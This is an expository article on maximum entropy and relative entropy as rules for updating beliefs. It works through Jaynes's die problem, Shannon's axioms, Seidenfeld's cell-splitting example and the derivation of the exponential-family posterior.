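# Maximum entropy and relative entropy as rules for updating beliefs under incomplete information

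## Degrees of belief, new information and the problem of incomplete constraints

The relative entropy update is a rule for choosing probabilities when the available information rules out some sets of probabilities but leaves more than one. A person starts with one set, learns a condition that the new probabilities must meet, and adopts the set that meets it and departs least from the old one. Relative entropy measures this departure, and is zero when the two sets are the same and positive otherwise. The maximum entropy rule is an older special case, which the physicist Edwin T. Jaynes proposed in 1957 as a foundation for statistical mechanics (which derives the bulk behaviour of matter from the statistics of its particles) and as a general method of inference. Physicists, statisticians, economists and philosophers have argued ever since about when the two rules are justified, and much of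 the argument depends on what one takes probability and information to be.

### Probability as degree of belief

Frequentists define the probability of an event as the share of cases in which it occurs over a long run of identical trials. Bayesians define probability as a person's confidence that a statement is true. The physicist Caticha (2008) lists cases where the frequentist definition works poorly in *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics*. Nobody can count over a run of Mars-like planets to find the probability of life on Mars, and the probability that a far-off digit of π is a 7 involves no trials at all. The relative entropy update uses the Bayesian definition. It concerns the beliefs of an ideally rational person, so evidence that real people reason differently does not count against it.

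Bayesians disagree about how much freedom people have in assigning probabilities. Subjective Bayesians allow two reasonable people with the same evidence to hold different probabilities, provided each set is coherent. Objective Bayesians, such as Jaynes, want the same information to lead to the same probabilities. Caticha places himself between the two, holding that translating information into probabilities always involves judgement but that the rules for revising those probabilities can be objective.

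A probability distribution assigns a number to each outcome in a list, where exactly one outcome must occur. The numbers are never negative and sum to one. The distribution a person holds before receiving a piece of information is the prior, written q, and the one they hold afterwards is the posterior, written p. The posterior from one update serves as the prior for the next.

The expected value of a quantity is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. For a fair die it is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6)/6 = 3.5 spots. Ten actual throws may well average 4.1, but the expected value is still 3.5 because it depends on the distribution rather than on the data.

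### Conditionalisation and Jeffrey's rule

Suppose a person learns that some event E is true. Under conditionalisation, the standard Bayesian rule, the new probability of any statement A is its old probability conditional on E:

p(A) = q(A and E) / q(E).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* splits the procedure into two steps. The person first sets the probability of every possibility incompatible with E to zero, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to one. In a medical case from *Inertial Updating with General Information* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2025), a treatment may bring a patient no improvement, partial improvement or complete improvement. Suppose the doctor's prior probabilities for these outcomes are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. On learning that the patient is responding, the doctor changes them to 0, 0.6 and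 0.4.

Partial improvement is still one and a half times as probable as complete improvement, as it was before the news. The usual defence of the scaling step is that both possibilities are compatible with the evidence, so the evidence gives no reason to change their relative probability. *Conditionalization*, a chapter for a handbook of epistemology, gives a different reason: learning should reflect past suppositions. Someone who thought partial improvement 60 per cent likely supposing there was a response should still think so after learning that there was one.

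Evidence often makes nothing certain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey described a gambler who knows that a horse called Mudrunner excels on muddy courses. She glances at a black sky and grows more confident that the course will be muddy, without becoming sure of it. Jeffrey's rule covers this situation. When the probabilities of a set of exclusive alternatives E₁, E₂, … change, the person keeps the probabilities conditional on each alternative fixed:

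p(A) = q(A|E₁)p(E₁) + q(A|E₂)p(E₂) + …

If a report raises the doctor's probability of a response from 0.5 to 0.8, her new probabilities are 0.2 for no response, 0.48 for partial improvement and 0.32 for complete improvement. The ratio of partial to complete improvement remains 3 to 2. Raising the probability of a response to 1 gives the same result as conditionalisation.

### Information that is not an event

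Conditionalisation needs an event as input, and Jeffrey's rule needs a new probability for each member of a set of alternatives. Much information comes in neither form. Dominiak and his co-authors give everyday examples, such as that the chance of rain tomorrow is between 60 and 70 per cent, or that scenario A is at least twice as likely as scenario B. In *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods*, Gaifman and Vasudevan (2011) add two kinds that dominate the literature on entropy. One is a stated expected value, such as an average of 4.5 spots from a die. The other is a stated conditional probability, as when a lost soldier hears over the radio that if she is in Red territory, the chance that she is in its Headquarters area is 3/4.

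The die problem comes from lectures Jaynes gave at Brandeis University in 1962. Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* reproduces his wording, in which someone has tossed a die many times and reports only that the average was 4.5 spots, rather than the 3.5 expected from an honest die. The problem is to find the probability of each face on the next toss. Jaynes treated the report as fixing the expected value at 4.5, a step some people have criticized.

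For a single throw of a die, an event is a set of faces, such as {2, 4, 6} for "even". No set of faces corresponds to "the expected number of spots is 4.5". Every face remains possible, so there is no face whose probability should drop to zero. In a passage that Gaifman and Vasudevan quote, Jaynes says that a statement specifying a mean "cannot be used as a conditioning statement in Bayes' theorem", because it is not about any event in the space.

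What the statement does rule out is distributions. It is a constraint, a condition that the posterior must satisfy. A die has six probabilities, and they must now obey two equations, one for the sum and one for the expected value. Four of the six numbers remain free. Here are three distributions that satisfy the constraint exactly:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
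| Six favoured, other faces equal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Four or five only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| One or six only | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 4.5 |

These distributions assign very different probabilities to a six. Mixing any two of them produces another distribution with the same expected value, so infinitely many satisfy the constraint. Among them, the probability of a six takes every value from 0 to 0.7. A higher probability would make the expected value too large, even if all the remaining probability fell on the face with one spot. The constraint excludes the fair die and many other distributions, but it does not determine the probability of a six.

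A committed Bayesian could reply that the soldier should treat the arrival of the message as the event and conditionalise on that. She would then need a probability of hearing those exact words on the radio for each place where she might be. Dominiak and colleagues object that people seldom have such probabilities, especially for messages they had not foreseen. They also prove that if these probabilities are unrestricted, essentially any way of revising beliefs counts as Bayesian. The reply can still work for someone who knows how the sender picks messages. She should use that knowledge, and Dominiak and colleagues show that their framework then reproduces the ordinary Bayesian answer. Without it, the advice to conditionalise on the message is compatible with almost any posterior, so it gives little help in choosing one.

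### What agreement with the information leaves open

Caticha (2021), in *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*, points out that a posterior must agree with the new information, but that this requirement is far too weak because many internally consistent posteriors satisfy it.

The weakness is also present when the evidence is a plain event, but familiarity with conditionalisation hides it. A doctor who learns that the patient is responding must give "no improvement" probability zero. Probabilities of 0, 0.6 and 0.4 for no, partial and complete improvement satisfy this requirement, but so do 0, 0.01 and 0.99. Dominiak and colleagues make this precise by representing the event E as a constraint, the set of all distributions in which E has probability 1. Conditionalisation picks one member of that set by assuming that the evidence gave no reason to change the ratio between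 the probabilities of partial and complete improvement.

A general rule would take any prior and any constraint that some distribution can satisfy, and return a posterior that satisfies the constraint. Several further requirements seem hard to reject. If the prior already satisfies the constraint, the rule should leave it unchanged, as Gaifman and Vasudevan assume for every updating method they consider. The rule should agree with conditionalisation when the information is an event, and with Jeffrey's rule when it is a new probability for an event. Caticha uses this strategy throughout his lectures. A general theory must give the right answer in special cases where the answer is known, and enough such cases may rule out all candidates but one.

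The answer should also not depend on how the problem is described. Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference*, illustrate this with a building whose three floors have four, three and two rooms, where the task is to estimate how many people are in each room. Learning that the first floor holds seven people rather than five should not change the estimates for the other floors. It should also not change the estimated proportion of the first floor's occupants in each of its rooms, because a floor total gives no information about how people are divided among the rooms.

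One way to build a rule for updating beliefs is to rank the candidate distributions and choose the best one that the constraint allows. If the ranking is consistent, so that preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C, one can represent it by assigning a number to each distribution. The posterior is then the allowed distribution that maximises or minimises this number, but one still has to decide how to assign the numbers.

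Dominiak and colleagues prove that a family of measures of distance from the prior, including relative entropy, agrees with Jeffrey's rule in the case of one event and its complement. These measures give the same posterior when the information is an interval for the probability of an event, but they can give different posteriors when it is a statement such as "A is at least twice as likely as B". Two people could then share a prior, accept the same information and extend Bayes' rule equally faithfully, yet reach different posteriors. Justifying relative entropy in particular therefore requires a premise beyond conditionalisation.

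### From Laplace to Caticha

The search began with the choice of a first distribution. Jacob Bernoulli in 1713 and Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1812 gave equal probabilities to alternatives when they saw no reason to favour any of them, a practice now called the principle of indifference. Caticha notes that the principle does not explain what to do when there is such a reason. In 1948 Claude Shannon, while studying the capacity of communication channels, derived a formula for the amount of uncertainty in a distribution, the Shannon entropy. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced a measure of one distribution relative to another in 1951. According to Holmes, in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, Jaynes came across Shannon's work in the Princeton library as a graduate student and saw that it had uses beyond communication. In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957),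 Jaynes proposed choosing the distribution of greatest Shannon entropy among those that fit the information, because it is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson instead laid down axioms for how a method of updating should behave, and so avoided having to say what uncertainty is. John Skilling contributed the idea of ranking distributions in 1988, and from 2003 Caticha developed the approach into a general method of updating that has both the maximum entropy rule and Bayes' rule as special cases.

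### Assigning a first distribution and revising one already held

In that history, Laplace and Jaynes were assigning probabilities to someone who had none, while Shore, Johnson, Skilling and Caticha were revising probabilities that someone already had. The two tasks are easy to confuse because the distribution with the greatest Shannon entropy is also the one with the smallest relative entropy from a uniform prior, in which every outcome is equally probable. Some writers have concluded that assigning probabilities is just updating from a uniform prior. Gaifman and Vasudevan disagree. They regard the uniform distribution as only a technical device in assigning probabilities, since at that stage there are no beliefs for it to represent.

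The die shows how much the results of the tasks can differ. Suppose an inspector knows that a cheat has weighted a die to favour the six and left the other faces alike, so her probabilities are those in the first row of the table. She then learns that the expected number of spots is 4.5. Her distribution already has that expected value, so updating doesn't change it. A stranger with no view about the die who learns the same thing and applies the maximum entropy rule gets probabilities that rise steadily from the one to the six. Neither has made a mistake, because they accepted the same constraint but started with different information.

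On Gaifman and Vasudevan's reading, Jaynes used maximum entropy only to choose a prior, and then conditionalised on events for as long as that choice held up. Their example is a coin with sides numbered 0 and 1, which have probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, so the expected value is 2/3. If a hundred tosses average 0.4, conditionalising on that average does not change the probabilities for the next toss, because the prior treats the tosses as independent with known chances. A follower of Jaynes would instead conclude that the original constraints had left something out, discard the prior, and choose a new one, in the simplest case by maximum entropy with an expected value of 0.4. Gaifman and Vasudevan decline to call this updating, since the old probabilities play no part in the new choice.

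The distinction also matters for criticism. Suppose a method lets a person foresee that, whatever value she learns, her probability for some event A will either fall or stay the same. Gaifman and Vasudevan argue that if she already has a probability for A and considers a fall a serious possibility, that probability is too high by her own standards. They think this criticism does not apply to someone who has not yet adopted any probabilities, but that his position is hardly better.

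The two tasks also need different justifications. Someone assigning probabilities has to justify the uniform starting point, which depends on how the possibilities are divided up. The *Bayesian Epistemology* entry gives the example of a square whose side is between 1 and 4 centimetres long. If belief is spread evenly over the length, the probability that the side is under 2 centimetres is 1/3. If belief is spread evenly over the area, which runs from 1 to 16 square centimetres, the probability is 3/15, or 1/5. Someone updating probabilities can take the prior as given, but has to justify keeping as much of it as the new information allows.

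## Shannon entropy and the maximum entropy rule

To choose the least committed distribution, one needs a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, Jaynes used the Shannon entropy:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

An outcome with probability zero adds nothing to the sum. H is zero when one outcome is certain, log 2 (about 0.693) for a fair coin, and log 6 (about 1.792) for a fair die. With n outcomes, H is at most log n, and only the uniform distribution reaches that value.

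### Shannon's three conditions

Shannon wanted to measure how uncertain people are about an outcome when they know the probabilities and nothing else. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) he set three conditions on such a measure:

- **Continuity.** H varies continuously with the probabilities, without jumps.
- **Growth.** When n outcomes are equally probable, H increases with n.
- **Grouping.** If one breaks a choice into two successive choices, the original H equals the H of the first choice plus the H of the second, weighted by the probability that the second choice arises.

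Shannon illustrates grouping with three outcomes that have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One can choose among them directly, or toss a fair coin, take the first outcome if it lands heads, and otherwise choose between the other two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The final probabilities are the same, so the uncertainty should be too: H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½H(2/3, 1/3).

Shannon proved that only −K Σ pᵢ log pᵢ meets all three conditions, where K is a positive constant that sets the unit. The proof begins with equally probable outcomes. A choice among eight of them is equivalent to three successive two-way choices, so the grouping condition makes its H three times that of a single two-way choice. In general, sᵐ equal outcomes have m times the H of s equal outcomes. The logarithm has this property, and the growth condition rules out every other function that does. For any whole numbers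 s and t greater than 1, each power tⁿ lies between neighbouring powers sᵐ and sᵐ⁺¹. Because H increases with the number of outcomes, the ratio of its values for t and s lies between m/n and (m+1)/n. The ratio of log t to log s lies in the same interval, which shrinks as n grows, so the two ratios must be equal.

Grouping then extends the result to unequal probabilities. Imagine six equally likely slips of paper, three marked A, two marked B and one marked C. Drawing a slip is the same as choosing a letter and then choosing among the slips with that letter. With K = 1,

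log 6 = H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) + ½ log 3 + ⅓ log 2

and so H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) is about 1.011. The same argument works for any probabilities that are fractions, and continuity covers the rest.

The grouping condition excludes most rival measures. For example, 1 − Σ pᵢ² is also continuous and also grows with the number of equally likely outcomes, but it violates grouping. For Shannon's three outcomes, it equals 0.611 for a choice made in a single step but 0.722 when the two steps are added up. Someone who saw no need for the grouping condition could use this measure instead, and would get different probabilities for the die.

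Shannon wrote that the theorem was "in no way necessary for the present theory" and that the real justification for his definitions lay in their implications. Jaynes, however, thought that the theorem turned a procedure from physics into a general method of inference. In 1956, according to Holmes, Jaynes called Shannon's work the most important by any scientist since the Dirac equation. That same year, Shannon published a short piece urging moderation in applying information theory to other fields.

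### Jaynes's reason for the rule

Shannon's theorem applies to distributions one already has. It doesn't imply that someone still choosing a distribution should pick the one with the most uncertainty. Jaynes added that step with the maximum entropy rule, arguing that any other choice assumes something the information does not contain. *Entropy?* (2017) restates his reason as a dilemma, in which any other distribution either discards information one has or assumes information one lacks. Caticha calls the underlying principle an ethical one, of intellectual honesty.

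When the only constraint is that the probabilities sum to one, the rule gives the uniform distribution, so the principle of indifference is a special case. Other constraints usually make equal probabilities impossible. As *Probabilistic Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2015) explains, moving any two probabilities closer together while keeping their sum fixed raises the entropy. The rule therefore keeps the probabilities as even as the constraints allow.

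The maximum entropy rule also avoids assuming connections between quantities. Shannon showed that the entropy of a pair of quantities is at most the sum of their separate entropies, and equals that sum only when they are independent. Someone who knows the probabilities for each of two dice, but not how the dice are related, will therefore treat them as independent if she follows the rule. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, extended this to repeated trials. If the only information is that the expected number of successes in n trials is np, the rule gives each sequence with r successes the probability pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ, the same as for independent trials with a known chance p. Jaynes argued that any correlation would be an arbitrary assumption. But independence is a strong assumption too. Someone who makes it will not change her probability for the next trial even after a hundred successes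 in a row, which seems a strange result of not knowing whether the trials are connected.

*Uncertain Reasoning Using Maximum Entropy Inference* (2013) questions the step from "least information" to "highest H". People should go beyond the given information, in the ordinary sense of the word, as little as possible. But it does not follow that they should minimise a mathematical function called information, especially since its value depends on the list of possibilities it is applied to.

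### Deriving the exponential form

Suppose the constraint fixes the expected value of a quantity f at F, where f has the value fᵢ for outcome i. The task is to maximise H subject to two equations:

Σ pᵢ = 1 and Σ pᵢfᵢ = F

The standard technique is to subtract each constraint from H, multiplied by an unknown number called a Lagrange multiplier:

L = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ − α(Σ pᵢ − 1) − λ(Σ pᵢfᵢ − F)

At the maximum, a small change in any pᵢ leaves L unchanged to first order. Setting the derivative with respect to pᵢ to zero gives

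−log pᵢ − 1 − α − λfᵢ = 0

and hence pᵢ = exp(−1 − α)·exp(−λfᵢ). The first factor is the same for every outcome, and its only job is to make the probabilities sum to one. Writing it as 1/Z gives the exponential form:

pᵢ = exp(−λfᵢ)/Z, where Z = Σ exp(−λfᵢ)

The remaining multiplier λ must make the expected value equal F, so it satisfies Σ fᵢ exp(−λfᵢ)/Z = F, or equivalently −d(log Z)/dλ = F. The second derivative of H with respect to each pᵢ is −1/pᵢ, which is always negative, so the solution is the only maximum.

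The exponential form follows from considering small shifts of probability between the faces of a die. Moving a little probability from the three, half to the two and half to the four, changes neither the total probability nor the expected number of spots, so the constraint permits the shift in either direction. At the maximum, the shift must leave H unchanged to first order, which requires p₃² = p₂p₄. The same holds for any three consecutive faces, so each probability must be a fixed multiple of the one before.

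With several expected values, each has its own multiplier, and pᵢ is proportional to exp(−λ₁f₁ᵢ − λ₂f₂ᵢ − …). Jaynes points out that nobody has to check beforehand whether the pieces of information overlap. If the existing distribution already implies a new expected value, that value's multiplier is zero and the distribution stays the same. If the expected values contradict each other, the equations have no solution.

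### The Brandeis die

In the die problem, f is the number of spots and F is 4.5. Write x for exp(−λ), so that the probability of k spots is proportional to xᵏ. The condition on the expected value becomes Σ (k − 4.5)xᵏ = 0, which simplifies to

3x⁵ + x⁴ − x³ − 3x² − 5x − 7 = 0

This equation has one positive root, x ≈ 1.449, so λ ≈ −0.371. The multiplier is negative because an expected value above 3.5 requires the probabilities to rise with the number of spots. Adding the six powers gives Z ≈ 26.66.

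| Spots k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xᵏ | 1.449 | 2.100 | 3.044 | 4.411 | 6.393 | 9.265 |
| Probability xᵏ/Z | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

The entropy of this distribution is about 1.614. The distribution that favours the six and treats the other faces equally has the same expected value but an entropy of 1.498. The one confined to fours and fives has an entropy of 0.693, and the one confined to ones and sixes has 0.611.

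If the expected value is 3.5 instead, the equation becomes 5x⁵ + 3x⁴ + x³ − x² − 3x − 5 = 0. Its only positive root is x = 1, which makes λ zero and gives every face a probability of 1/6. Someone with no information would assign equal probabilities and already expect 3.5, so the constraint has no effect.

Maximizing the rival measure 1 − Σ pᵢ² with the same average of 4.5 gives a different distribution, whose probabilities rise in equal steps from 0.024 for a one to 0.310 for a six. Both distributions are smooth and satisfy the constraint. Jaynes's charge that others assume too much therefore also applies to his own answer, because the reported average implies neither that each face is 1.449 times as probable as the one before nor that the steps are equal. Preferring the maximum entropy answer requires accepting H as the measure of how much a distribution assumes.

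### Splitting six faces into fourteen cells

Even after accepting H, one still has to choose the outcomes over which to calculate it, and the answer depends on that choice. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed this in 1986 with another die, whose expected number of spots is 55/14, or about 3.93. Applied to the six faces, the rule again gives rising probabilities, each about 1.16 times the one before.

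Seidenfeld then divided the same six results more finely, into fourteen cells. One can picture a lamp that lights after each throw, with one possible colour after a one, two after a two, three after a three, two after a four, and three after a five or a six. Each combination of face and colour is a cell, and the number of spots still depends only on the face. Equal probabilities for all fourteen cells already give an expected value of 55/14, so the rule selects them. Adding the cell probabilities for each face gives the last row below.

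| Spots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cells | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Rule applied to six faces | 0.111 | 0.129 | 0.150 | 0.174 | 0.202 | 0.234 |
| Rule applied to fourteen cells | 0.071 | 0.143 | 0.214 | 0.143 | 0.214 | 0.214 |

The probability of a one falls by more than a third between the two calculations, and a three becomes more probable than a four, even though both use the same constraint and there is no new information about which faces are likely.

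Shannon's grouping condition explains the disagreement. Suppose face k has nₖ cells, all equally probable given that face. Choosing a cell means choosing a face and then one of its cells, so

H(cells) = H(faces) + Σ pₖ log nₖ

The last term is larger when more of the probability is on faces with many cells. The first answer is the least committed distribution over the six faces, where its entropy is 1.760 against 1.735 for the second. The second is the least committed over the fourteen cells, where its entropy is 2.639 against 2.614 for the first.

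A defender of the rule can fairly reply that the two calculations use different information. Treating fourteen cells alike is a judgement about the cells, and someone with no reason to make it shouldn't apply the rule to them. The same applies to the six faces. The physical symmetry of a cube is a good reason to treat them alike, but the Brandeis answer still depends on that judgement as well as on the number 4.5. When a problem has no such symmetry, the rule doesn't help choose the list of outcomes. The rule can therefore meet Jaynes's demand for objectivity only if the prior information includes which outcomes to treat alike.

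### Continuous quantities

A quantity that varies continuously has no natural list of outcomes. Shannon extended his formula by replacing the sum with an integral over a probability density p(x), which gives the probability per unit of x:

H = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

Shannon showed that, among continuous distributions with a fixed standard deviation, the Gaussian has the greatest entropy. If x must be positive and its mean is a, the exponential density (1/a)·exp(−x/a) has the greatest entropy. He also warned that the entropy of a continuous distribution, unlike that of a discrete one, depends on the coordinates.

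The rule therefore gives conflicting probabilities, as the principle of indifference did for the side and area of a square. Suppose the side x of a cube is between 0 and 1 metre. With no other information, maximising H over x gives a probability of 1/2 that the side is less than half a metre. Maximising H over the volume, x³, gives the same event a probability of 1/8, because a side of less than half a metre means a volume of less than 1/8 of a cubic metre.

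As with the die, each answer has the higher entropy by its own measure. If one calculates H over the side, a belief uniform in the side has an entropy of 0 and a belief uniform in the volume has −0.432. If one calculates it over the volume, the values are −0.901 and 0. (An entropy below zero is possible here because a density can be greater than 1.)

For Shannon's purposes this didn't matter. The capacity of a communication channel depends on a difference between two entropies, and a change of coordinates alters both by the same amount. Jaynes was using entropy to rank distributions, and a change of coordinates can reverse the ranking. Jaynes conceded that Shannon's theorem holds only for discrete outcomes and that the integral was "not the result of any derivation". He proposed to derive the right expression by starting with a large number N of discrete points and letting N grow. Let m(x)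 be the share of the points per unit of x. A point near x then has a probability of about p(x)/(N·m(x)), and the discrete entropy approaches

log N − ∫ p(x) log[p(x)/m(x)] dx

The term log N is the same for every distribution, so it can be dropped. The remaining expression doesn't depend on the coordinates, because p and m change in the same way when the variable changes from side to volume. But someone has to choose m, and the answer for the cube depends on whether the points are spaced evenly along the side or in volume. If the only constraint is the range of x, the maximum occurs when p is proportional to m. Jaynes therefore acknowledged that m is itself the prior for "complete ignorance", which the rule had seemed to provide.

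Jaynes tried to find m by looking for changes that leave a problem the same. Suppose two observers want to estimate the rate r at which a random event occurs, and their clocks run at different speeds. If neither knows anything about the time scale, their states of knowledge are the same, so they should use the same function f for their priors. Since one observer's rate is a constant c times the other's, consistency requires f(r) = c·f(cr) for every c, so f(r) must be proportional to 1/r. The argument works when one can specify which changes make no difference. Jaynes admitted that "complete initial ignorance" by itself is too vague to fix a prior. For the cube, it doesn't determine whether equal intervals of side length or equal intervals of volume should get equal probability.

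*The Art of Probability Assignment* (2012) concludes that using Jaynes's procedure to assign probabilities is untenable. By its account, the procedure gradually became a rule for updating probabilities, so people still needed a prior to represent ignorance. The die example has such a prior too. Over the fourteen cells, the rule in effect compares the probability of each face with the reference value nₖ/14, and over the six faces it compares each probability with 1/6. Because 1/6 is the same for every face, dividing by it doesn't change which distribution has the highest entropy. The formula for H can therefore omit the reference distribution, which relative entropy includes as an explicit prior.

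## Relative entropy as distance from a prior

For a prior q and a candidate posterior p over the same outcomes, relative entropy is

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The relative entropy D is the average of log(pᵢ/qᵢ) weighted by pᵢ, where pᵢ is the new probability of an outcome and qᵢ is the old one. An outcome with pᵢ = 0 adds nothing. If pᵢ is positive where qᵢ is zero, D is infinite, so an update with finite D never gives positive probability to an outcome that the prior ruled out. The same is true of updates by Bayes' theorem. Caticha (2003), in *Relative Entropy and Inductive Inference*, therefore advises against giving an outcome probability zero unless one is absolutely certain it can't happen.

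With n outcomes and a uniform prior, every qᵢ is 1/n and the formula becomes

D(p‖q) = log n − H(p)

Minimising D then maximises H, as the maximum entropy rule requires. Caticha writes S[p,q] for −D(p‖q) and maximises it, so "maximise the relative entropy" in his papers means the same as "minimise the relative entropy" in most of statistics.

### Why D is never negative

Single terms of the sum can be negative, since some probabilities must fall when others rise. The whole sum can't be. Caticha proves this from the fact that log x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Putting qᵢ/pᵢ in place of x and averaging with the weights pᵢ gives

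−D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ≤ 0

The sums cover the outcomes where pᵢ is positive. Over those outcomes, the pᵢ add up to one and the qᵢ add up to at most one, which gives the last step. D is zero only if qᵢ = pᵢ for each of these outcomes, and then the two distributions are the same.

D is not symmetric, however. Suppose one distribution gives a coin equal chances of heads and tails, and another gives heads 0.9 and tails 0.1. The relative entropy of the even distribution from the lopsided one is 0.511, and 0.368 in the other direction. Csiszár (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, warns that D is not a distance in the strict mathematical sense, and neither is the sum of its values in the two directions.

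### Why the posterior comes first

When a constraint arrives, the prior q is fixed and the posterior is the p that minimises D(p‖q). Minimising D(q‖p) instead fails when the evidence excludes an outcome that had positive prior probability. The doctor whose prior for no, partial and complete improvement was 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 moved to 0, 0.6 and 0.4 on learning that the patient was responding. For this change D(p‖q) is log 2, or 0.693, but D(q‖p) is infinite because an outcome with prior probability 0.5 now has probability zero. D(q‖p) is also infinite for every other distribution that excludes "no improvement", so minimising it could not pick out a posterior.

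The reversed order is also useful. Csiszár and Shields (2004), in *Information Theory and Statistics*, show that maximum likelihood, which chooses the model that makes the observed data most probable, amounts to minimising D(observed frequencies‖model). Here the first distribution is the known one. Caticha also found a requirement on updating that leads to D(q‖p), though he judged it much less useful in practice.

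### The general solution

Suppose the constraint fixes the expected value of a quantity f at F. The derivation is the one for Shannon entropy, with D in place of H and the same multipliers α and λ. Setting the derivative with respect to pᵢ to zero now gives log(pᵢ/qᵢ) + 1 + α + λfᵢ = 0, and hence

pᵢ = qᵢ exp(−λfᵢ)/Z, where Z = Σ qᵢ exp(−λfᵢ)

The value of λ must again make the expected value equal F. The only difference from the maximum entropy solution is the factor qᵢ. Since log(pᵢ/qᵢ) equals −λfᵢ − log Z, the relative entropy of the posterior from the prior is

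D(p‖q) = −λF − log Z

*The Reweighting Principle in Statistical Mechanics* (2026) treats the solution as a reweighting of the prior, which multiplies each outcome's probability by a positive weight that depends only on its value of f. Two outcomes with the same value of f therefore keep the same ratio of probabilities. Because the weight is positive, it can make an outcome very improbable but can't exclude it. The paper distinguishes information that reweights outcomes from information that removes them.

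Suppose the doctor scores no, partial and complete improvement as 1, 2 and 3. Her prior expected score is 1.7, but she now accepts that it should be 2. If x = exp(−λ), the three posterior probabilities are proportional to 0.5x, 0.3x² and 0.2x³. An expected score of 2 requires scores 1 and 3 to be equally probable, so 0.5x = 0.2x³. That gives x² = 2.5, x ≈ 1.581 and λ ≈ −0.458.

| Score k | 1 | 2 | 3 | Sum |
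|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Prior × xᵏ | 0.791 | 0.750 | 0.791 | 2.331 |
| Posterior | 0.339 | 0.322 | 0.339 | 1 |
| Contribution to D | −0.1317 | 0.0225 | 0.1791 | 0.0699 |

The doctor's update gives D = 0.0699. She could also satisfy the constraint by assigning one third to each outcome, but D would then be 0.0702. Someone with a uniform prior would keep those probabilities, because they already give an expected score of 2. Minimising D(q‖p) instead would have given the doctor 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, so the order of the arguments affects the posterior as well as the value of D.

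### The chain rule and finer outcomes

Group the outcomes into cells. Write Pⱼ and Qⱼ for the total probability of cell j under p and q, and p(i|j) and q(i|j) for the probability of outcome i given that cell. Since pᵢ = Pⱼ·p(i|j), the logarithm in D splits in two:

log(pᵢ/qᵢ) = log(Pⱼ/Qⱼ) + log[p(i|j)/q(i|j)]

Averaging both sides over p gives the chain rule:

D(p‖q) = D(P‖Q) + Σ Pⱼ D(p(·|j)‖q(·|j))

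The relative entropy over the fine outcomes equals the relative entropy over the cells plus the average relative entropy within them. Neither term can be negative, so D never increases when outcomes are merged. Csiszár and Shields prove that inequality for a family of measures that includes D.

If the constraint concerns only the cell totals, we can take any posterior that satisfies it and reset the within-cell probabilities to their prior values. The constraint still holds, and the last term becomes zero. We then only have to minimise D(P‖Q), which is the same problem we would have had without the finer description.

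Suppose the doctor divides complete improvement into a quick recovery, with prior probability 0.15, and a slow one, with 0.05. Both score 3. The update gives them 0.254 and 0.085, which keeps the ratio at three to one and the total at 0.339. The maximum entropy rule, which uses no prior, gives each of the three original outcomes a probability of 1/3. When complete improvement is split in two, the probabilities become 0.369, 0.261 and 0.369, where the last is the total for both kinds of recovery. Its answer for Seidenfeld's die changed in the same way with the fourteen cells.

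In the building example, Trésor and colleagues identify the prior with the fixed rule for dividing a floor's total among its rooms.

### Continuous quantities and changes of variable

For probability densities, the sum becomes an integral:

D(p‖q) = ∫ p(x) log[p(x)/q(x)] dx

Caticha shows that this is the limit of the discrete formula. If we divide the range into intervals of width Δx, the two probabilities for an interval are about p(x)Δx and q(x)Δx. The width cancels in their ratio, so we don't have to discard a growing log N term as we did with Shannon entropy. The factor introduced by a change of variable also cancels, as it did in Jaynes's expression with m(x).

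*Eclectic Notes on Uncertainty, Information, and Classical Dynamics* (Chakraborty, 2024) describes a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 unit. Ann, a hypothetical inspector there, spreads her belief evenly over the side length x, while Ben, another, spreads his evenly over the face area y = x².

In terms of the side, Ann's density is 1 and Ben's is 2x, so the relative entropy of his distribution from hers is

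∫ 2x log(2x) dx = log 2 − ½ ≈ 0.193

In terms of the area, Ann's density is 1/(2√y) and Ben's is 1. The integral becomes ∫ log(2√y) dy, which is again log 2 − ½. If Ann and Ben each update on a constraint, neither posterior will depend on whether they calculate with sides or areas, as long as they convert the prior along with everything else.

### When there is exactly one answer

An updating rule should give an answer, preferably only one. Csiszár proved that exactly one allowed distribution minimises D from the prior when the set of allowed distributions is convex and closed and has at least one member with finite D from the prior. A convex set contains every mixture of its members, and a closed set contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members.

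Only one distribution can minimise D under the constraint, because the curve t log t bends upwards everywhere. This means that an equal mixture of two different distributions has a smaller D than the average of their two values. If two distributions tied for the minimum, their mixture would also satisfy the constraint and would have a smaller D than either.

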